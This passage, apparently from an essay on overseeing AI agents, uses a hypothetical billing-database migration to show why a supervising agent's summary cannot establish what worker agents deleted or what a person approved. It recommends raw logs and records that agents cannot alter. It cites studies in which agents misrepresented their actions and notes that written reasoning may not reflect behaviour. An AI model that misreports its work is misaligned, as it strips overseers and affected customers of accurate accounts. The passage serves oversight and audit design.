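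Both kinds of rules depend on somebody being able to find out what happened. Suppose a customer disputes a refund six months after the migration, and the record that would settle it is gone. Suppose also that the company has kept only the supervising agent's summary, which includes the sentence "With approval from the head of billing, the workers removed 212 duplicate customer records."

| What the overseer wants to know | What the summary shows | What else the company would need |
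| :- | :- | :- |
| How many records the workers deleted | A figure that nobody has checked | The database's own log |
| Whether worker 4 asked before deleting | Nothing | The original question, with its time |
| What the head of billing read | Nothing | The forwarded message, exactly as it appeared |
| What the head of billing approved | "Approval", without any conditions | The exact reply |
| Whether worker 4 received the whole reply | Nothing | The message that the software delivered |
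| Whether any questions went missing | Nothing | The workers' own lists of questions |
| Why worker 4 considered the records duplicates | Nothing | Its transcript and the files it opened |

If the head of billing approved only 203 deletions, the summary is wrong on the point that matters most to the customer. The company can't tell whether the supervising agent changed the answer, worker 4 ignored it, or the head of billing approved too much, so it can't fix the cause or say who was responsible.

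In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, about 10% of the failures involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One participant in their user study now always checks the changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software provide its own evidence, such as screenshots or short video replays, so that people don't have to depend on the agent's account.

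Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend checking summaries against raw logs of the agents' actions. A log is better evidence of what a worker did than a transcript is, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what drove its behaviour. A transcript can still show which files the worker opened and which message it received before it deleted anything.

Keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts may contain customers' personal data. The most useful records are small. Fifty questions, the forwarded messages, the replies and the list of deliveries would fit in a short document, and a log of the deletions would add little to its length. The company can keep these records for as long as disputes are likely and delete most transcripts sooner. The agents should not be able to change any of the records.

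Complete records can show that the head of billing opened the message at 10:42 and replied at 10:43, but not how carefully that person read it. They also don't include questions that neither agent thought to ask.

A reviewer can find some of those missing questions by going through the database's log and, for each permanent deletion, looking for a person's approval that covers that record. Starting with the summary would show the reviewer only the deletions that the supervising agent mentioned.
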